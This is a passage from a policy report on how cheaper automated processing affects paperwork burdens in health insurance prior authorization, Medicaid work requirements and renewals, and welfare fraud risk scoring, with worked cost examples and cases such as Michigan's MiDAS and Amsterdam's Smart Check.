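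Cheaper paperwork matters much more for the drugs that insurers had left unrestricted. Brot and colleagues simulated requiring prior authorization for all of those drugs too. Spending fell by about $182 per person per year, but the paperwork cost about $222, because so many people take common drugs and each of them would need a request. The savings would exceed the paperwork costs if a request cost less than about $18. In the survey that the researchers relied on, doctors' offices that filed electronically spent $5.20 per request. At that price, the paperwork would cost about $90 per person per year, leaving a net saving of about the same amount. The simulation extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since insurers had never restricted many of these drugs. It also suggests that patients would bear the loss, since about 91% of those deterred from the newly restricted drugs would take nothing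 instead, compared with about half under the existing requirements.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people each receive $1,200 a year from a program, and the agency introduces a yearly check that takes each of them an hour. Three people drop out, two of them eligible and one not, which saves the agency $3,600 in payments. If processing costs $60 per person, the agency spends $6,000 and loses $2,400 on the check. If processing costs $1 per person, it spends $100 and gains $3,500. It breaks even at $36 per person. These figures cover only the agency's budget, not the effects on anyone else.

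A fuller account also includes the recipients' losses. Suppose that an hour of their time is worth $15, or $1,500 for all 100, and that a dollar lost by an eligible person counts as $1.50, because that person is poor, while a dollar lost by an ineligible person counts as nothing. The two eligible people who drop out lose $2,400, which counts as $3,600. When processing costs $60 per recipient, the total is 3,600 − 6,000 − 1,500 − 3,600, or minus $7,500. At $1 it is minus $1,600. Cheaper processing reduces the waste, but the check is still a net loss to the public as a whole, and the agency now has a financial reason to impose it.

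These assumptions matter, and reasonable people could choose others. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Total at $60 per check | Total at $1 per check |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −$7,500 | −$1,600 |
| A dollar lost by an eligible person counts as 1 | −$6,300 | −$400 |
| The check takes recipients no time | −$6,000 | −$100 |
| Two of the three who drop out are ineligible | −$5,700 | +$200 |
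| The check also stops two ineligible people from ever enrolling | −$5,100 | +$800 |

The check is a bad idea in every row at $60, but at $1 it can be worth having if it mostly removes ineligible people or discourages them from applying. Unrath found the mix in the first row, two eligible people for every ineligible one, in California's reporting months. Counting an ineligible person's loss as nothing also favors the check, since some ineligible people are only slightly over the income limit.

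The agency's financial result is the same in most rows. At $1 per check, it gains $3,500 whether or not the people who leave are eligible, and whether the form takes a minute or an hour. When processing was expensive, the budget office could object to the same check as the claimants, though for a different reason, but once processing is cheap, only the claimants object.

### How much the cost was holding back

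Some insurers have done this arithmetic explicitly. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes internal documents from CVS, which owns Aetna and sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. In 2019 CVS was developing a model that could automatically approve requests for hospital and other inpatient admissions. One setting approved a request if the saving on reviewers' time was larger than the expected cost of approving something a reviewer would have refused. This is the rule in reverse, since the insurer skips the check when k exceeds d × b. By this rule, if reviewing gets cheaper, fewer requests are worth approving unread. CVS began using the model in 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities, which care for patients after a hospital stay.

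Other figures in the same documents suggest that cost had stopped being much of a restraint on reviewing the most expensive care. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 admission requests would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. At those rates, reviews pay for themselves if more than about 0.7% lead to a denial, and CVS was denying roughly 15%. Some of those denials were presumably correct, and the purpose of review is to make correct denials, but CVS had little need for cheaper software to make reviews profitable.

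Insurers had apparently been passing up savings elsewhere. In the drug plan simulation, restricting every drug lowers spending by $182 per person, and the insurers' share of the cost is about $39, yet insurers had not done so. Something other than processing cost must have stopped them. Members may leave a plan that restricts every drug, and an insurer may keep only part of the saving, since Medicare subsidizes the plans. Brot and colleagues also cite research in which doctors became less willing to contract with insurers that denied claims more aggressively.

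Cost did not reliably restrain public agencies either. California kept its quarterly reports until 2013, although the federal government had urged it for years to require them less often. State officials blamed legislative, political and technological obstacles. Like Missouri, California paid part of the cost of a check whose savings went to the federal government.

A shortage of staff can also be a burden, as it was for Mary Holmes in Missouri. Software that could interview her for SNAP at any hour would have helped. Cheap processing makes it easier for an institution to ask for more information, but it also shortens the wait for people who have already provided what was asked.

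Processing costs probably limited burdens where each payment was small and the agency handled the forms itself, as in food assistance. Cheaper checks could change which checks those agencies find worth doing. Processing costs mattered much less where a single denial saved thousands of dollars or someone else did the paperwork.

### More checks, aimed at particular people

Processing costs in American health care are already falling. CAQH (2025), an industry group that surveys insurers and healthcare providers, estimated that the number of medical administrative transactions rose by 10% in a year, to 68.8 billion, while spending on them fell by 9%, to $75.3 billion, or about $1.09 each, down from $1.33. More than half of the insurers surveyed now use AI. Most of these transactions are routine, such as sending a bill, so the rise does not mean that insurers are checking patients more often.

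Cheaper processing mainly allows an institution to check more often. Suppose the invented program pays $100 a month and people who miss a monthly check return a month later, so each lapse saves the agency $100. At $60 per check, checking would save money only if more than 60% of recipients lapsed each month. At $1, just over 1% would be enough. Such lapses are common. Of the Californians who left SNAP, 10% were back within a month and 18% within three. Each recipient would also spend 12 hours a year on the checks, worth $180 at the earlier rate, which would not appear in the agency's budget. Monthly checks could help recipients in one way, by letting the agency learn of a pay rise within weeks and stop an overpayment before it becomes a large debt.

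An institution can also start checking things it used to let through. Medicare, for example, is running a pilot that uses AI to review some treatments in its traditional program.

Software can also decide whom to check. A model trained on past cases can estimate d and b for each claimant, so the agency can apply the rule to one person as well as to a hundred. Suppose a model selects ten of the hundred recipients, including the three who would drop out. Even at $60 per check, the agency would spend $600 and save $3,600. Good prediction can therefore make expensive checks worthwhile for the agency even if processing costs don't fall.

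Choosing whom to check can spare claimants paperwork. California already asks households of older or disabled people with no earnings to recertify only every 36 months, because their incomes rarely change. If an agency used a model to choose whom to check, a model that predicts who is ineligible would spare most eligible people, but one that predicts who will drop out would select people who have trouble with paperwork. Past records make it hard to tell those people from ineligible ones. If an agency in California had trained a model on who left SNAP in reporting months, two-thirds of its examples would have been households that appeared eligible.

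In the worst version, insurers would aim refusals at people who will not contest them. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, argued on PBS in November 2025 that insurers' long records of past claims make it easy to pick out patients who are expensive and unlikely to appeal, or unlikely to live until an appeal ends (Rogin, Mufson and Immell, *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*). The worry is reasonable, because few patients appeal and those who do can wait months or years for a final decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*. Oliva described what insurers could do, but gave no example of one that had done it.

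The documents in the Senate report come closer to showing the practice, but they don't show it either. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss uses of machine learning in decisions about care after a hospital stay, an area where the company had been losing many appeals. Their notes from the following month include the idea of using past appeals to "flag" similar cases, and the question of what the company could do during review "to change the outcome of the appeal". The stated aim was to make the correct decision early and so avoid an appeal. The subcommittee's staff inferred that the company may have been trying to avoid errors for patients likely to appeal, not to reduce wrongful denials in general. If so, a patient predicted not to appeal would have received a less careful decision. That reading is plausible, but the notes record a question for a later meeting, and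 the report contains no evidence that UnitedHealthcare built such a tool.

A March 2020 CVS presentation made it a "top priority" to predict how many appeals its denials would produce. Such a forecast could simply help decide how many people to hire for the appeals department. CVS had collected the data and planned a first version within a month, but never put the model into use. One party's staff wrote the report, and Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* included a response that the report "mischaracterizes" its subject. On the evidence so far, two large insurers had the data to try targeting refusals at people who will not appeal, but nobody has caught either of them doing it.

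Automation also makes a deliberate burden easier to deny. When Los Angeles welfare offices enforced their document rule more strictly in busy months, welfare workers knew it and told the lawyers' interviewers. Software can apply a stricter setting without any clerk noticing. The result may also have an innocent explanation. In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee heard that, in testing, an automated model had shortened reviews and increased the share of requests that reviewers denied. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but an outsider who saw only the denial rate could not tell. On the other hand, software settings leave a written record. CVS labeled the two settings of its approval model "Maximize savings" and "Maximize auto-approvals", which is a clearer record of the choice than a supervisor's hint to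 a clerk would have been.

### Using cheap processing to remove the check

An institution that can process a form for a dollar can often get the same information for a dollar without the form. This is the best reason to think AI will reduce burdens. If the agency in the example matched its recipients against wage records and found the one ineligible person, it would save $1,200 and spend $100. Nobody would lose an hour, and the two eligible people would keep their benefits. The net gain would be $1,100, both for the agency and for the public as a whole, which is better for the public than any row of the table.

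The information needed for a check often exists already. Unrath suggests that states could use their own administrative data to find households that no longer qualify, instead of asking recipients to report. Brot and colleagues suggest that health insurers could similarly consult a patient's electronic records instead of sending the doctor a form, although patients might not want an insurer to see that much. They also cite a study of physical therapy in which most of the benefit of reviewing requests came from monitoring and little from the hassle. If that holds more widely, an insurer that read the records itself would lose little by dropping the hassle. Matching records would also remove much of the need for ordeals, though databases don't show how much a person wants a benefit.

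Government records are often incomplete for poor people. California's wage data cover about 90% of workers but leave out self-employment, which appears on about a sixth of the state tax returns that include a SNAP recipient. The data are quarterly, while SNAP eligibility is monthly. They also don't show who has moved in or out of a household. An agency that relied on them alone would miss some ineligible people and wrongly flag some eligible ones. But it could use the records to renew simple cases and send questions only to households whose records are incomplete.

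The larger obstacle is that the agency saves more with the form. In the example it gains $3,500 from the form and $1,100 from the match, and the $2,400 difference equals the benefits of the two eligible people who dropped out. An agency that wants eligible people to be paid will choose the match, but an agency or insurer that looks only at its own spending will choose the form, however good the records become. *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a 2026 paper on government permits, finds that automated eligibility checks can reduce delay, but that some other reforms depend less on what the technology can do than on whether institutions are willing to use it.

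CVS faced this choice in March 2022. The agenda for a meeting on automating prior authorization noted a "significant opportunity in increasing auto-approvals", but also that the company had set aside a plan to reduce the overall number of requests because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Large insurers have since said that they are reducing the burden of prior authorization. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote that the insurers "have claimed" to be doing so.

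## Repeated proof: automated applications, reporting and renewals

Medicaid will soon be a major test of whether agencies use automation to reduce paperwork or to demand more of it. Congress passed a budget law in July 2025 that requires states to check, starting in January 2027, whether certain adults work, study or volunteer for about 80 hours a month. The rule covers about 20 million people, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). The law also requires states to renew many of these adults' coverage every six months instead of every year. For both checks, states can use records they already hold or ask recipients for proof.

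### How an eligible person falls out

A renewal starts with an identity check, in which software checks the name, birth date and Social Security number on file against government records. To open an online account, a person may also have to photograph a driver's license or answer questions drawn from their credit history. Someone who has changed their name, has no smartphone or has never borrowed money can fail these checks and then has to phone or visit an office.

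The agency then looks for evidence it already has. Under the 2025 law, people can meet the work requirement by earning at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so software can search wage records for that amount without counting hours. It can also search for exemptions, which cover parents of young children, caregivers and people with serious illnesses, among others. KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reports that Nebraska, the first state to enforce the rule, searches Medicaid claims and data held by credit agencies. If the search succeeds, the person keeps their coverage without filling in anything, which officials call an *ex parte* renewal.

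The search works badly for people who are paid in cash, volunteer or look after a relative, because few databases record their hours. It probably also works worse for new applicants than for current recipients, since a state has no Medicaid claims for someone it has never insured.

Anyone the software can't match gets a request for documents. CBS News reported that six states plan to use AI to help process documents and match data. A language model could read a crooked photo of a pay slip, or write a letter that names the one missing item instead of listing everything that might be needed. But the person still has to receive the letter and get the document. Some will have moved, and some will have an employer who won't put their hours in writing.

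If a state can't verify someone's work or exemption, it must explain what it needs, and the person then has 30 days to provide it, according to PBS News' *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*. Software can send reminders for almost nothing, and reminders raised enrollment in the California insurance trial, but they do much less for someone who is waiting for a doctor's letter.

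When the deadline passes, the software can often close the case without any further decision, which results in a procedural denial. Missouri's software did this to Mary Holmes.

Small risks at each step add up. Suppose an eligible person has a 98% chance of completing each of five steps: passing the identity check, receiving the letter, getting the document, sending it correctly and having the agency record it in time. The chance of completing all five is about 90%, or about 82% over two renewals a year. An *ex parte* renewal avoids most of these steps, so the share of people the software can match matters more than the wording of the agency's letters.

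### Arkansas and Georgia

Arkansas was the first state to fully implement a Medicaid work requirement. From June 2018, adults aged 30 to 49 had to file monthly online reports showing that they worked or did something similar for 80 hours a month, or that they were exempt. By early 2019, the state had removed 18,000 people, most of whom had never filed a report. A federal judge halted the program that March.

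Sommers, Chen and colleagues, in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), surveyed low-income adults by telephone before, during and after the program, comparing Arkansans in the affected age group with other Arkansans and with people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. The requirement reduced coverage through Medicaid and the subsidized insurance marketplace by 13.2 percentage points and raised the uninsured rate by 7.1 points. It did not increase employment, even after 18 months, though state and federal officials had argued that jobs might take longer to appear. Most of the coverage losses reversed after the judge blocked the requirement.

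More than 95% of the people in the affected group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. The rule covered about 100,000 people, according to KFF Health News. If 95% of them met it or were exempt, at most 5,000 were ineligible, and at least 13,000 of the 18,000 people removed had only missed a report. This estimate is rough because only 15% of the people the researchers tried to survey responded, and some may have overstated how much they worked. But the survey would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that most of the people removed were eligible.

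Many of them probably didn't know what they had to do. A third of the affected group had heard nothing about the policy and nearly half were unsure whether it applied to them, according to a Commonwealth Fund summary of the first six months. In late 2019, more than 70% of Arkansans surveyed didn't know whether the requirement was still in effect. The burden of learning the rules fell on people who should have had little trouble complying, since they were already working.

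Among people who had lost coverage in the previous year, half reported serious trouble paying medical debt, and 64% had put off taking medicine because of the cost. People leave Medicaid for many reasons, and Sommers and colleagues could not tell who had lost coverage because of the work requirement, so these figures are better evidence of the harm of losing coverage than of the effect of the rule.

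Arkansas's losses were visible because people who had coverage lost it. Georgia's Pathways to Coverage program requires proof of work before it covers anyone, so the burden there mostly results in people never enrolling.

### The renewals of 2023 and 2024

Many people can lose benefits for procedural reasons even without a work rule. During the pandemic, states kept people on Medicaid in return for extra federal money, and they resumed ordinary renewals in spring 2023. KFF, a health policy research organization, counted more than 25 million people removed by autumn 2024, 69% of them for procedural reasons.

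A procedural denial does not prove that the person was eligible or wanted to stay enrolled. Opportunity Arkansas, a group that defends the state's Medicaid removals, argues in *Are Arkansans really losing Medicaid coverage for "paperwork issues"?* that most people only had to give minimal information, sign a form and return it, and that many who didn't had probably gone back to work and found other insurance.

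*Coverage and Access Changes During Medicaid Unwinding*, a survey of low-income adults in Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas in the autumn of 2023, partly supports this. It found that 12.5% of the adults who had been on Medicaid since March 2020 were no longer enrolled. Of those, 52% had other coverage and 48% were uninsured. Some of the uninsured may have earned too much for Medicaid without getting insurance from an employer, so we can't tell from the survey how many people the states removed wrongly. But it is unlikely that almost half of the people who lost Medicaid had stopped wanting health insurance.

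The share of adults who had lost Medicaid ranged from 7% in Kentucky to 16.2% in Arkansas, which suggests that states' procedures affect how many people lose coverage. The samples were small, but the survey's estimates closely tracked the states' own records.

### What the 2025 law adds

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expects the new work rule to take coverage away from many people who comply with it. It projects that 2.9 million people will lose coverage in 2034 because they neither meet the requirement nor qualify for an exception. It projects that another 2.8 million, almost half of the total, will lose coverage even though they meet the requirement or qualify for an exception, because the rule adds steps to the application. *The role of nonfinancial factors* (Hong and Hopkins, 2026) describes how CBO made these estimates.

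The office also estimates that about 10% of the adults who face renewals every six months will lose coverage at the first extra renewal. More frequent checks do detect income increases sooner, but the office expects only 30% of those losses to follow a finding that the person is ineligible. The other 70% would be procedural, meaning that the person missed a step in the renewal.

These are projections, and states' choices will affect how many people lose coverage. Most states told KFF in early 2026 that they were adopting less restrictive policies (*An Early Look at Policy Decisions*), but seven planned to start early or demand stricter proof than the law requires. In November 2026, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, let states delay enforcing the rule until the end of June 2027. States that take this option will assess whether people meet the requirement but won't deny or end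 anyone's coverage solely for failing to meet it. States have until December 11 to choose, according to *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026).

The delay lets a state run the whole cycle without removing anyone from coverage. If the software fails to match thousands of people who turn out to be working, officials can learn this from a list of names instead of hearing from hospitals that patients have lost coverage. Families USA's *Nebraska’s Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* reports that Arkansas, whose officials have seen what happens without such a delay, had already planned to begin in July 2026 without removing anyone until the law required it.

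### Nebraska's first months

Nebraska applied the work rule early, to new applicants from May 2026 and to existing recipients whose renewals fell due from July. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told Tradeoffs that staff review every denial several times before it goes out. These reviews can catch a wrong decision, but if someone's medical record never reached the file, later reviewers won't see it either.

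Nebraska says the launch of its Medicaid work rules has gone well. Its health department told NPR (*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026) that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and that 93% of existing recipients kept their coverage. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) gives a much less favorable reading of the state's figures. It reports that at least 1,090 people had lost or been refused coverage. Of the existing recipients who lost it at renewal, 92% had not provided information the state asked for, and the state had not shown that they weren't working.

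Most recipients will face two renewals a year from 2027. If 7% continued to lose coverage at each renewal, about 14% would lose it within a year, although some would come back. The count of 1,090 applicants harmed by the new paperwork is incomplete, because the state put another 4,434 in a category for people who could not enroll for "any other reason". If the new paperwork stopped a quarter of them, the number harmed would double. The state could settle this by publishing the reasons those applicants could not enroll.

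Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old man from Omaha, told NPR that he had recently learned he had kidney cancer when a hospital called to say that Medicaid no longer covered him. He said a representative at the state's call center told him he had not fulfilled his work requirement. McCreary also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and the federal rules exempt people with serious illnesses. He canceled a CT scan and postponed a specialist appointment by a month. KFF Health News reviewed documents that confirmed the diagnosis, but the description of the calls is McCreary's own.

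Most states outsource the computer systems that determine eligibility, under contracts often worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nebraska runs its own, but it still planned to spend $8.2 million over two years on contractors for the work rule and the more frequent renewals, or about $117 for each of the roughly 70,000 people the work rule covers. The new checks are therefore not yet close to free. Public Consulting Group of Boston and Covendis of Atlanta supplied staff. The governor had said the state would not hire more workers for the new rule, and in July he froze hiring across the government. Clinics and advocates blamed many of the early problems on poor training and too few staff.

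Under the break-even rule in the previous section, $117 is a small obstacle when a year of coverage costs thousands of dollars. But the federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering these adults, so Nebraska keeps only a small part of any saving. Money alone is therefore a weak explanation for the state's early start.

### The reasons officials give

The officials' main reason for the rule is work. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, wrote that welfare "should be a hand up, not a hand out", and House Speaker Mike Johnson called the requirement "common sense", Good Morning America reported. Gonshorowski said it would help people move toward economic stability. Many voters also believe that adults who can work should do something in return for public help, whether or not the rule raises employment.

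Work requirements, though, have a poor record of raising employment. The policy had no measurable effect in Arkansas, and SNAP's work requirement did not raise employment or earnings either. One reason may be that few of the people covered are idle. In Nebraska, about two-thirds of adult recipients who are neither elderly nor disabled already work or attend school, and some of the rest are sick or caring for someone.

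Saving money is a more realistic aim. The CBO expected the work rule to reduce federal spending by more than $300 billion over ten years. It also expects that nearly half of the people who lose coverage will have complied or been exempt, so a large part of the saving would come from people Congress intended to keep covered. Some legislators may vote for the rule to save money and others to get recipients to work. Perfect data matching would disappoint only the first group, because fewer eligible people would lose coverage and the saving would shrink.

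CMS says it wants the matching to work. It has advised states to use data they already have before asking people for information, and to test how their systems handle missing or conflicting data. Dan Brillman, the official in charge of Medicaid, said that if data show someone is working, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it." This advice is good, and it is harder to reconcile with an intent to deter eligible people. Nebraska had neither the advice nor the extra time when it designed its system.

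### Social Security's front desk

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, cited fraud when it tried to tighten identity checks. In March 2025 the agency announced that people who could not verify their identity online would have to go to an office to claim benefits or change the bank account that received them. Until then, they could do both by phone. Thieves had been impersonating recipients to redirect their payments, so the concern was real. But the agency was also planning to cut about 7,000 of its 57,000 jobs, and it predicted in a memo that its offices would get 75,000 to 85,000 more visits a week.

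Within a month, the agency postponed the rule and exempted people claiming disability benefits, then in April let everyone continue claiming by phone. Software would check phone claims for signs of fraud, and only people it flagged would have to come in. In principle this is a much better check, because it leaves most callers alone. In May, Nextgov/FCW reported that, according to internal figures for the first weeks, the software had found two probably fraudulent claims out of more than 110,000, and the checks had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%.

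Finding two in 110,000 does little to justify a delay that affected so many people. A check can deter fraud that never appears in its results, so the figure doesn't prove that this one was useless. But the agency's evidence of fraud was mostly about changes of bank account, while the software screened new claims.

In the summer of 2025, the same agency then put an AI agent on its national phone number to answer questions that staff used to handle. Its published average wait fell from about half an hour in January to under ten minutes by September. For someone who wants to know when a payment will arrive, getting an immediate answer from a machine is a clear improvement, and much better than waiting in Missouri's queue of 692 people.

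However, the average wait is a poor measure of whether callers got what they needed. It left out the time people spent waiting for the agency to call them back, and a caller who gives up on the automated agent does not lengthen the queue. To know whether the automated agent had reduced the burden, an agency would have to count how many callers phoned again about the same problem.

AI agents are also part of a plan to manage with fewer staff. The federal chief information officer said in August 2025 that AI was "100%" how the administration meant to make up for staff who had left, according to Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical tracker of federal AI projects. Whether callers benefit depends on what happens when the AI agent fails. Someone with a complicated disability claim needs a person who can decide it, and staff cuts make that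 person harder to reach.

### Using the same records to skip the check

Some states already renew coverage for most of their Medicaid recipients without a form. In September 2025, before the work rule, Nebraska used existing data to renew coverage for 88% of the people who kept it, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska*. The average over the previous six months was 69%. Yet 53% of the people who lost coverage lost it for procedural reasons. Good data matching does not prevent procedural denials among the people it misses, who may have the most complicated lives.

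States can still match data under the work rule. Nebraska renewed 2,449 people because they met the activity requirement, and 97% of them did so through the income threshold. Georgetown Center for Children and Families notes that it isn't known how many of these the state confirmed from its own data. Still, income is the easiest thing for a computer to find, and almost no one kept coverage by documenting volunteer hours or a training course. Of everyone who kept coverage, 61% were exempt, mainly as parents or because of poor health. A state that searched thoroughly for wages, children and diagnoses could probably spare most people the form.

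Agencies can also use records to enroll people who never applied. The Combined Application Project did this with food assistance (SNAP) for recipients of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for elderly or disabled people with very little money. Nearly all SSI recipients qualify for SNAP automatically because they have already passed SSI's income and asset checks, yet more than half never enroll. A 1997 law gave people the right to apply for SNAP at the Social Security office where they applied for SSI, but staff there often lacked the information to complete the application, and applicants still needed a separate interview with the SNAP agency.

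Between 1995 and 2010, eighteen states adopted the project, which waived the interview. In some states, the Social Security caseworker asked whether the applicant wanted SNAP and sent the details to the state electronically. Others mailed a short form to people who already received SSI. New York went further, opening a SNAP case for every eligible recipient and mailing a payment card.

Kleinman compared SSI recipients aged 60 and over in states that adopted the project with those in states that did not. Kleinman also compared single recipients, whom most adopting states covered, with couples, whom many left out. The project raised SNAP take-up by 8 to 13 percentage points, or about 17% to 24%. That gain was larger in percentage points than the gain from letters alone among older Pennsylvanians, and much of it came without anyone having to make a phone call.

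The increase was larger among recipients who were more likely to go short of food, although the sample was too small to be sure. In the Pennsylvania trial, by contrast, people who responded to a letter were less needy than those who had enrolled unprompted. The difference makes sense if letters mostly help people who can act on them, while automatic enrollment also reaches those who can't.

Automatic enrollment raised take-up more than the other versions did, but states chose their own versions, so some of the difference may reflect the states. It worked less well where people lived far from a store that accepted SNAP. New York treated recipients as having opted out if they did not use the card within 90 days, but they only had to buy food to meet that deadline.

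## Suspicion at scale: risk scores and fraud flags

New York used records it already held to open food assistance cases for people who had never applied. Agencies can also search their records for recipients whose claims look wrong. Anyone flagged, honest or not, then has to send documents, live without the payment or dispute a debt.

### From a score to a demand for proof

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a risk score on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants can request an advance to live on until their first payment. DWP has screened these requests since May 2022, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

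DWP trains a model on past claims, some of which turned out to be fraudulent. The model scores each new request by how likely it is to be fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who may need more evidence from the claimant before approving or rejecting it. Caseworkers don't see the score. They also get some requests from a comparison group, so they can't assume the model has flagged every request they review.

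Other agencies have treated flagged people much more harshly. Some stopped payments before asking any questions, and some went straight to demanding money back.

Past cases are an imperfect guide to fraud, because an agency only knows about the fraud it looked for. If investigators used to check foreign claimants more often, the files will contain more fraud by foreign claimants, and a model trained on those files will give them higher risk scores. The skew can grow if the agency keeps adding the results of new investigations to the training data. Checking some people at random helps, because it shows how much fraud there is among people the model would not have flagged.

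### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a program has one million recipients, of whom 1% are committing fraud. A model flags 80% of the fraudulent recipients and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 8,000 of the 10,000 people committing fraud and 49,500 of the 990,000 who are not. Only about 14% of the 57,500 people flagged are committing fraud.

This is quite a good model. Its flags are right about fourteen times as often as random picks, which would be right 1% of the time. Most of its flags are still wrong because honest recipients outnumber dishonest ones by 99 to 1, and the model wrongly flags a small share of them.

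The agency can change these numbers by moving the threshold. The table uses invented but plausible figures for the same program.

| Threshold | Fraudulent recipients flagged | Honest recipients flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 9,900 | 34% |
| Middle | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| Low | 9,500 | 198,000 | 5% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches another 3,000 fraud cases and flags another 39,600 honest people, about 13 for each extra case. Moving from the middle to the low threshold flags 99 honest people for each extra case. Choosing among these thresholds is a policy decision that no statistical method can settle, even if an analyst makes it in a settings file. It depends on how bad it is to miss a fraud and how bad it is to flag an honest person, which in turn depends on what the agency does to people it flags. Flagging thirteen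 honest people might be acceptable if each of them gets a phone call, but not if each loses a month's rent.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common the problem is. If 10% of recipients were committing fraud, 64% of the same model's flags at the middle threshold would be right. Flags for any error will be right much more often than flags for fraud, because errors are more common. DWP checked a random sample of Universal Credit claims in 2024–25 and found 24% of them incorrect, counting errors as small as 10 pence.

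At the other extreme, the software that screened phone claims for the U.S. Social Security Administration found only two probable frauds in more than 110,000 claims. At that rate, a million claims would include about 18 fraudulent ones. The model in the example would catch 14 or 15 of them and flag 50,000 honest claimants. The software could have missed some frauds, but the true rate would have to be many times higher for most flags to be right.

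### Accusations without a caseworker

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system decide fraud cases without caseworkers. In 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. It bought MiDAS, a $47 million system that began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000 people by 2015.

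The 93% error rate often reported for MiDAS applies to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* gave a reversal rate of 47.5% for the cases the agency had reviewed that year. A few months later Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reported that the finished review of 62,784 cases had reversed 85% of the accusations. These figures cover different sets of cases and are hard to reconcile, but even the lowest means that almost half the accusations it covers were wrong.

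An agency that accuses someone of fraud normally has to prove it, but a MiDAS accusation stood unless the claimant disproved it. The system also searched six years of old claims, so some people had to account for payments from 2007. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) notes that they had only a few days to respond. Few people could find an old pay slip that fast, and someone who had moved might never see the letter. When claimants' lawyers asked for the evidence behind the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce any. Australia's Robodebt scheme likewise left people to disprove debts that a computer had calculated.

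The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been added automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017. In January 2024, more than nine years after the first accusations, a judge approved a further $20 million for the harm that followed. Only about 3,200 people, roughly one in twelve of those wrongly accused, shared that settlement, which averaged about $6,250 each before legal fees.

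MiDAS, which Engstrom calls a crude algorithm, did this without a risk score. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a more sophisticated algorithm. The system wrongly accused about 20,000 families of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a model that adjusted itself over time with no meaningful human oversight and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Families fell into debt, some people lost their jobs or homes, and some couples divorced.

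Amnesty International, a human rights organization, blames the model's design for the discrimination and describes the feedback loop that past cases can create. But officials, not the model, had to decide what would happen to a family with a high score. Flagging Dutch and foreign families equally often would have spread the harm more evenly, but with the same demands for repayment, it might not have reduced the total harm.

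### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Rotterdam also used a risk score to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the categories built into the score should have revealed its bias before the city used it. The bias fell hardest on migrant mothers in deprived areas. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to the newsroom that it had never audited its model for bias. An agency that doesn't run such a test can't know which groups it wrongly flags. Rotterdam has since dropped its model.

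Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model, Smart Check. The model scored new welfare applications using 15 pieces of information, excluding gender, nationality and ethnic background, and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It did this work before the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, set rules for high-risk systems. It gave its code and test results to journalists, who describe the project in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

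The city had to define fairness before it could test the model for it. The table shows how the original model treated applicants with and without a Dutch background on four reasonable measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
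| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

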